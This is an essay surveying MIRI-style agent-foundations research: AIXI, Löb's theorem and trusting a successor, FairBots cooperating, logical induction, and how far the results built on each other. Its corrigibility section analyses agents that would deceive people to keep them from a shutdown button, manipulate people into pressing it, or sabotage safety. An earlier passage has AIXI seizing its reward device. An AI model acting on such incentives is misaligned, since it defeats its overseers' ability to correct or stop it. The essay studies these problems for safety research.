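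Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. Each number is the material White ends up gaining, with a pawn worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

| White's move | If Black gives one reply | If Black gives the other | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −5 | −5 |

Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so B loses a rook and A wins a pawn. White should play A. In symbols, the value of the position is

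max(min(1, 2), min(9, −5)) = max(1, −5) = 1.

This rule is called minimax. To evaluate a whole game, the machine scores the final positions as 1, 0 or −1 and repeats the calculation at every earlier position.

No real machine could search every line of play in chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 10¹²⁰ lines of play in a 40-move game. A computer that checked a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. But the same paper explains how a real machine could play, by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating how good each position is from the material, the pawn structure and the number of moves available. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same general approach with far faster hardware and much better estimates. Someone who understood chess machines only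 as well as Poe did could not have started work on Deep Blue.

Poe also noticed that the Turk sometimes lost. He thought a real machine would always win, because beating all opponents was no harder "as regards the principle" than beating one. Shannon called this a non sequitur. But Poe would have been almost right about a machine with unlimited computing power, because the same search that lets it play at all would let it play perfectly, though perfect play might guarantee only a draw. Real chess programs lose because they have to stop searching early.

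Shannon mentioned another perfect player, a dictionary listing the right move for each of some 10⁴³ positions. This unbounded solution is much less helpful than search. A search that is cut short still gives a sensible move in any position, while a dictionary with most of its entries missing gives no move in most positions. (Chess programs do use partial dictionaries, for openings and for endings with few pieces.) Whether an unbounded solution can guide practice therefore depends on how well a scaled-down version works.

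Chess is also an unusually convenient example because its rules define both the legal moves and the goal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) observed that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define exactly. He offered a definition meant to cover all of these problems.

### AIXI

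AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent that learns to collect reward in an unknown world. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method starts with every program that a universal machine could run, drops those whose output conflicts with the data so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.

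Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The 10-bit program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the method predicts that the next digit is 0 with probability 32/33. A 1 would rule out the 10-bit program. Hutter proved in 2001 that on any sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

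In AIXI, the programs take the agent's actions as input, and their output is what the agent then observes and how much reward it gets. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent into one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here aₖ is the action at the current step k, m is the agent's last step, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards still to come. Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over every observation and reward the agent might receive in response. The last Σ adds the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly that history, past and future, given the agent's actions. "Arg max" returns the best action instead of its value. In words, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing well and that shorter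 programs are more likely to describe the world.

AIXI's formula has the same structure as minimax, but it uses a weighted average instead of the opponent's worst reply. Suppose AIXI is at its last step and can choose A or B. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for A and 9 for B, and an 11-bit program predicts 2 for A and −5 for B. The 10-bit program gets twice the weight because it is one bit shorter, so A is worth (2 × 1 + 2)/3, about 1.3, and B is worth (2 × 9 − 5)/3, about 4.3. AIXI chooses B, but a minimax player would choose A because its worst reward is 1, compared with −5 for B.

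By construction, no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over these possible worlds with these weights. But no computer of any size can run AIXI, because it would first have to work out which programs ever produce the right output, which is impossible by Turing's argument about programs that never stop. A large enough computer could run Hutter's cut-down version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each a time limit t. AIXItl needs time of the order of t × 2ˡ, so each extra bit of allowed program length doubles the running time.

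Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proposed as a minimum standard for such ideals that an ordinary computer must be able to get closer and closer to the ideal the longer it runs. Otherwise, they wrote, the ideal would be "useless to guide practical research". They proved that AIXI as normally defined fails this standard, partly because it can be impossible to tell whether two actions are exactly tied. A variant that accepts any action within a small margin of the best meets it, but even then nobody can know in general how long the computer has to run before its answer is close.

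### Why AIXI wouldn't make diamonds

Soares asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal is far simpler than human welfare, but he didn't think anybody knew how to write a program that would pursue it.

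The program would have to model the world, predict the results of different plans and rank them by how much diamond they produce. AIXI can't do the ranking because its hypotheses are opaque. Each hypothesis is a program, and AIXI runs it and reads off the predicted observations and rewards without examining how it produced them. One such program might simulate atoms, while another produces identical camera images by a compression trick. Only the simulation contains anything that corresponds to carbon, and AIXI's formula includes no way to find it.

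A supervisor could press a reward button whenever AIXI made some diamond. AIXI would then maximise reward, and Soares points out that if it can reach the device that hands out the reward, its best plan is very likely to be breaking the device open and setting it to the highest score.

Readable hypotheses would not be enough either. A programmer might label the carbon atoms in the machine's model, but the machine might then discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. It would have to identify diamond again in a model that has no entry for carbon. People still know what a diamond is after this kind of change, but Soares knew of no algorithm that can do the same, even with unlimited computing power.

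A commenter on MIRI's essay suspected that the diamond problem comes from assuming unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, AIXI can replace all its other models with a single true one at the level of fundamental physics. A real machine would have to keep several models, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them. Its designers would then have to make sure that "carbon" in a coarse model matches the right particles in a finer one. The commenter expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that because any general AI would need it. If so, the diamond problem does not meet Soares's own criterion that a problem be uncrowded.

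Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, argued that extra computing power could make a problem harder to think about, because it tempts people to plan over an endlessly branching future. Soares replied that a programmer with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. That is true of the programmer, but it doesn't quite answer the worry that researchers who start by assuming unlimited computing power will choose the wrong questions.

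### An AIXI that does nothing

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One language might have a two-bit command for something that takes thousands of bits in another, so the choice of language determines AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. This matters little in Solomonoff induction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

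For any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as never doing anything, there is a prior that makes AIXI, say, 99 per cent sure that any departure from this behaviour will bring zero reward for ever. As long as AIXI complies, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as all the others put together, so its probability stays at 99 per cent. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a departure, with at best a 1 per cent chance of bringing 1, is worth at most 0.01. If doing nothing brings an average reward of 0.1, AIXI does nothing and never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

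With a prior of this kind, AIXI could stick to a rule that predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter titled one of their corollaries "Some AIXIs are Stupid". An earlier theorem had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, because for any agent, some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. Like the proof about the program that returned an empty list, the earlier theorem is valid but rules out almost nothing a user would want ruled out. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops even the cut-down AIXItl from taking any action.

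Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these strange languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them, and a serious attempt in 2010 failed. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013 explores enough to eventually perform well on average whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is a drawback in a theory meant to help with safety.

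The result counts against AIXI as a finished definition of intelligence, but it supports the habit of writing definitions down, because nobody could have proved anything like it about the vague idea of an agent that does well in many environments. Hutter helped find the flaw, and the warning about priors applies to a wide range of agents that learn by updating probabilities, including ones people could build.

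Later work has built on AIXI too. AIXI's formula covers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI, so AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that can represent themselves this way. It also lists alternatives prompted by AIXI's limitations, including MIRI's logical induction.

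### Did deep learning need an unbounded solution?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced today's AI systems. Soares classed it as a practical way to solve problems that people could already solve by brute force, such as answering questions about pictures, given a reliable way to score the answers. It therefore fits his test, but it doesn't show that anyone needed the brute-force solution first. Frank Rosenblatt was training simple neural networks in the late 1950s, before Solomonoff published his method and decades before AIXI.

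The best evidence on this point comes from people with good reason to defend the theory. Hutter and Shane Legg, who together developed AIXI's measure of intelligence, wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and other Google DeepMind researchers. The paper accepts that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI and that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, had likewise found that such descriptions of ideal agents had not helped people build real systems.

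By 2012, an approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought this answered the complaint that AIXI was only a theory, but the field pursued other methods. The theory may have influenced people's plans more than their methods. According to Soares, DeepMind's founders, including Legg, counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

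Genewein and colleagues also see a connection, in hindsight, between Solomonoff's method and deep learning. A network that learns to predict text well has in effect found a compact description of it, and Solomonoff's method favours compact descriptions. On this view, training ever larger networks on ever more text roughly approximates that method. They admit that the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. It may explain why deep learning works so well, but it doesn't show that Solomonoff's work led anyone to try it.

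For Soares, the purpose of solving a problem with unlimited computing power was to find concepts, such as the game tree in chess. He never expected anyone to run the ideal program. Deep Blue didn't search the full tree, and he wrote that DeepMind wasn't trying to implement AIXI. Probability theory is useful in the same way. Engineers can use it to see that a system that starts by giving a possibility zero probability will never learn that the possibility is true, however they build it.

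Cannell doubted that AI would have such concepts. He compared it with computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and test them by experiment because the trade-offs are too complex to analyse. Soares answered that the builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could have said the same. Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks eventually replaced them nearly everywhere else.

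In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a future programmer how an AI builds its model of the world, and he strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the algorithm. He wasn't sure whether Cannell instead expected the answer to be "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The second answer is much closer to what a programmer would have to say in 2026. A language model can usually identify whether an object in a story is a diamond, though nobody has written it a definition or can fully explain how it does this.

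So people can build very capable systems without passing Soares's test, which makes it a poor guide to what they will manage to build. The essay partly allowed for this, predicting that neural-network researchers would get quite far without theory but struggle to make their systems highly reliable. A network that recognises diamonds in ordinary stories might still accept a fake from a machine searching hard for the easiest way to make the network call something a diamond.

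## What has been proved about idealised agents, and did the results accumulate?

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators proved theorems about idealised agents, often ones with unlimited computing power. They asked whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way, whether two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, how to put a probability on an unproved mathematical statement, and how to build an AI that lets people switch it off.

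### Can an agent trust its successor?

A self-improving AI has to decide which new versions of itself to accept. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces this to a toy problem. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on.

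Suppose a program X says yes to chocolate and accepts another program Y only if it can prove that Y is a winner. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If we offer X a copy of itself, X turns it down. To prove that the copy is a winner, X would have to prove that the copy never accepts a program D that refuses chocolate. The copy would accept D only if PA proved that D is a winner. PA can easily prove that D is not a winner, so if it also proved that D is one, it would contradict itself. X therefore has to prove in PA that PA is free of contradictions, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

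Martin Löb generalised Gödel's result in 1955. Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem states that

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

So PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. Gödel's result is the case where φ is "0 = 1", because "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that PA never proves 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence.

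1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ". PA can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves that ψ has one. Putting these together, PA proves φ.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. We assumed that PA proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ. By step 1, it proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), applies the theorem to an agent that acts only on proofs. The agent takes an action b only if its formal system T proves b → G, meaning that if it does b, it will achieve its goal G. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The successor may be much better at finding proofs, so the agent can't check its future actions one by one. It needs T to prove, for every action b, that

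□(b → G) → (b → G).

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it already proves b → G for that action. If T proved this for every action, it would also prove that actions that wreck the goal achieve it. An agent that insists on this kind of approval must therefore either reject a successor as trustworthy as itself or reason in an inconsistent system and so approve any action.

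The agent could use a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses only T. But that successor would need to build one with a weaker system than its own, and each later successor would have to do the same, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to improve.

The obstacle can be partly avoided. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents, in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The toy problem has a simpler solution, in which X accepts Y only if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts nothing that X would reject. X then accepts its copy, since the copy obviously accepts nothing that X would reject. X is a winner if everything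 PA proves is true, but X can't prove that condition itself, so its designers have to take responsibility for it. The rule also stops any later generation from adopting a more permissive standard of proof, even if the new standard is better.

Other responses change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency* adds a notion of "assertibility" to arithmetic and considers limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency.

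*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the whole approach because AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It argues that an agent's proofs about the outside world rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a serious objection to the 2013 model as a description of real AI, and nobody in 2026 builds leading systems that act only on proofs. But it doesn't affect the theorem, and it doesn't settle whether a statistical reasoner has a similar problem with trust.

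Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were the first to turn this into a positive result, in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They sketched proofs about agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. The proof is short if the agent chooses its plan for every situation at once. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself produces the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't, so if only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

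Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled everything has no later self to trust. Their main theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time and doesn't know what its later choices will be. It needs much stronger assumptions, including that a rewrite changes only one future response and that the agent doesn't underestimate how good its future choices will be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by ε, it may prefer a rewrite, but by at most ε. For this preference to disappear as the agent learns, the error has to shrink to zero uniformly across all possible rewrites, which the note does not prove.

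### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

Suppose two players each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee separately described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that when both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. But adding even a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, because their code is no longer identical.

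*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It isn't obvious what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each program's cooperation depends on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists without hints. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

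Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of P, and this can be proved in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This is the same theorem that stopped an agent from trusting its successor. The argument doesn't yield mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. Vladimir Slepnev had worked out the proof of cooperation earlier, in an unpublished draft.

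Two FairBots don't need the same code to cooperate. If A is "the first cooperates" and B is "the second cooperates", PA proves both □A → B and □B → A. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B, so both cooperate. The programs can be written in different languages and can use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and score higher. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. The second proof has to use a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that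 PA never proves that program cooperates, and PA can't establish that about itself.

They failed to find a useful sense in which any such program is best, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it and rewards its rivals. When they considered whether intelligent agents would cooperate in real dilemmas, their answer was "In a word, no, not yet", mainly because the model assumes that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability and relies on proof searches that may take impossibly long.

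The proofs in the 2014 paper used agents that no computer could run, and the paper noted that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch proved a version that fits the problem. Let FairBot search only proofs shorter than k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that this version of FairBot cooperates with its copy. Roughly, the new theorem says that if PA can prove, for every k, that a proof of p(k) within the length limit would make p(k) true, then p(k) holds for every k above some threshold. The limit must grow fast enough with k, and it can because the key proof mentions k only in compressed form. A billion takes only 30 binary digits to write, for example, so when k is large the proof fits well within k characters.

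By this theorem, two different programs with different length limits will cooperate, provided both limits are large and each program cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. An exhaustive search is still impractical, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. But this is clear progress on the 2014 result, because a large enough computer could run these agents and no computer could run the earlier ones.

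Critch's paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. By then Caspar Oesterheld had proposed a program that needs much less computation. It cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so players don't need to agree in advance on which kind of program to submit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which is about getting several AI agents to work together, returns to the original FairBot and rederives its cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix.

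### Betting on mathematics

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is a 7, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent. Philosophers and statisticians had been proposing properties that good reasoning of this kind should have since at least 1950, when I. J. Good wrote about it, but those properties were hard to satisfy together.

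*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50 per cent. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which settles some of the bets. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount. As in cryptography, "efficient" means computable in polynomial time, but here the time is measured against the number of days the market has run rather than the key length.

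Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell one share, wait for the digit, and then sell another. It would gain 50 cents about nine times in ten and lose 50 cents the rest of the time, so it would average 40 cents a share and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must move towards 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits, even though no rule for unpredictable digits is programmed in.

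The criterion is based on Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's argument for the ordinary laws of probability, which showed that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement, so that a reasoner may accept a losing set of bets as long as no efficient method can keep finding such sets.

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm. The algorithm lists the efficiently computable trading strategies, gives each a limited budget and adds more of them to the market over time. Each day it finds prices at which these strategies together can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

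Many of the properties on the old lists then follow from the single criterion. In the limit, a logical inductor's probabilities obey the laws of probability. It learns to give high probabilities to a sequence of provable statements long before anybody proves them, if an efficient program can generate the sequence. Given enough time, it also predicts at least as well as Solomonoff induction.

A logical inductor can also reason about itself. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Over time, the price of such sentences converges to 50 cents, and no contradiction arises. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The 2013 agents, which acted only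 on proofs, couldn't do this. The inductor can because it only needs to expect its future conclusions to be better, not to prove that they are all true.

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to prioritise the questions worth working on. Its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor limits on how long that takes, so its prices on any given day may be nonsense, and an engineer couldn't use the theorem to draw conclusions about a particular machine at a particular time. The main achievement is the criterion, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented again in a shorter form.

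### An AI that lets people switch it off

An agent that maximises almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it will usually achieve less of the goal afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it in spite of this. They studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, and wanted a utility function (a score for outcomes, whose expected value the agent maximises) that meets five conditions:

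1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious idea is to score normal outcomes by the normal goal and give a fixed reward for shutting down after the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent can leave things alone, or pay 1 out of the value of normal operation to change the chance of a press to either 10 or 90 per cent. Its expected scores are:

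| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent has an incentive to keep people away from the button, perhaps by deceiving them. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and might do something alarming to make sure that happens. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. In this example a reward of exactly 10 avoids them, but a fixed number won't stay right for long, because the amount the agent would lose from a shutdown changes, for instance if it wins the lottery.

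They therefore tried a reward that adjusts itself, based on Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong had imagined people guarding an AI with explosives, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to whether they go off. If U_N scores the normal goal and U_S scores a proper shutdown, the agent's score after a press is

U_S + E(U_N if nobody presses) − E(U_S if someone presses),

where E means the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The last two terms compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down, so that on average it does equally well either way. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when asked, and won't pay anything to make a press more or less likely.

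Until someone presses the button, the agent pursues its normal goal as if nobody ever will, so it meets the first condition and a loose reading of the fifth. It fails the other three. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't make even a small extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous they are, because the compensation cancels out any loss it would suffer in a shutdown. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that methods of this kind remove an agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but that doesn't help if the machines it has programmed ignore the instruction.

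Another flaw is that the agent can gain by controlling when the button is pressed. Say it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if nobody presses it is 10, and the agent gets the same amount in compensation after tails. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. If an arm already pressed the button after heads, the agent would want to remove it, which breaks the second. Soares and colleagues worried that a more capable agent with no access to the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

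They thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might solve the coin problem, but the machinery problem seemed harder. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button will not use any resources to keep the button working, so the fourth and fifth conditions conflict. They also did not define a safe shutdown for an agent with, say, a half-finished building. They reported that none of the proposals met all five conditions and called the problem "wide-open".

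The paper fails as a theory of how to build a corrigible agent, as it openly acknowledges, but it was more successful as a statement of the problem. Eleven years later, Nayebi (2026) restates its five conditions as the starting point for new work. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, an extreme version of the bottom row of the table. Goldstein accepts that Soares and colleagues raised a major challenge by pointing out that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that the problem isn't so serious.

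### Did later work need the earlier results?

Results have accumulated if later proofs depend on earlier ones. A citation isn't enough to establish this, because it shows only that someone knew of the earlier paper.

The results on cooperation accumulated best. Barasz and colleagues took their main theorem from Löb and the FairBot argument from Slepnev. Critch replaced Löb's theorem with a bounded version so that the same argument would work for real programs, and the 2022 note used proof-based FairBots as one of its two ingredients. There are only a few results, but each builds on earlier ones. The bounded theorem is also of some interest to logicians who don't care about AI.

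Later researchers on self-trust took mainly a question from earlier work. Demski and colleagues adopted Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's idea that an agent should approve its successors without predicting exactly what they will do. But Demski and colleagues switched to probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, so their proofs use none of the 2013 constructions.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of whether the results accumulated, since it comes from a German research centre that took no part in MIRI's programme. It concerns the automated checks that decide whether an AI agent may update itself, and proves that no check that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Moser and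 colleagues rely on a theorem that Stephen Kleene published decades earlier, and they say that the ingredients of their proof are classical. An outside group is now working on a question much like MIRI's, which has some value, but its proof does not depend on MIRI's results.

Logical induction has the most impressive list of theorems, but less has been built on it so far than one might expect. Demski and colleagues want to use it to replace their assumption that an agent can judge its future choices so well. But their decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would also need probabilities for statements that list all its current beliefs, and these are far longer than any statement it has beliefs about. Sam Eisenstat has devised a modification to deal with the length. Earlier, in 2023, Martín Soto and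 Demski produced a version of the decision theory for logical inductors, but it was not very good and led to no theorem about self-trust.

Most of the people who extended these results had worked at MIRI or attended its workshops. That is normal for a young subject, but in cryptography people with no ties to Goldwasser and Micali soon built on their definition, and often tried to break it.

### MIRI's own verdict

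In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main research effort had largely failed, because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. This referred to a separate programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, although people often take it as a verdict on all of the institute's mathematics. MIRI's strategy of January 2024 went further, putting policy and public communication ahead of technical work. MIRI judged that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. The agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue independently.

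This judgement is damaging because it comes from people who had as much reason as anyone to want the programme to succeed, but it is mainly about how long the theory will take. Someone could think Critch's theorem is a sound piece of a future theory and still expect that theory to arrive decades too late.

The researchers who continued this work make modest claims about their results. Critch compared his work to that of Thomas Schelling, who began thinking about nuclear deterrence by analysing very simple games. Demski and colleagues still regard the 2013 paper as the start of their subject and hope to make its successors realistic one assumption at a time. They write that their theorems "have a long way to go" before yielding significant practical advice, and they expect even the next theorem, if they can prove it, to be "woefully unrealistic".

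## What have critics and funders asked the research to show?

The Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013) was asking the public for money years before its researchers proved any of these theorems, so donors had to decide what would count as progress. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that people laughed them off, but it didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors to do good. Over the next seven years, the institute's most careful critics similarly accepted that the problem deserved attention but doubted that this research was making progress on it.

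### Could anybody start work on Friendly AI?

Late in 2010, the pseudonymous author multifoliaterose argued on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, that nobody could make systematic progress on Friendly AI until somebody had "taskified" it, or broken the vague goal into concrete pieces that a person could start on. For example, making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has bread, peanut butter and a knife, but it is a problem for someone with no bread, because following the recipe won't help.

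The institute acknowledged in its research programme that proving theorems about the ethics of AI would first require a formal definition of ethical behaviour, itself a difficult research question. Multifoliaterose couldn't see how to start on even one part of this, such as getting a future AI to recognise humans as special, when nobody knew how such an AI would work inside. Approximations to AIXI at least suggested a way to divide up the problem of building a general AI. Nothing similar seemed to exist for making one Friendly, so Multifoliaterose asked whether anybody had even a tentative way to divide that problem.

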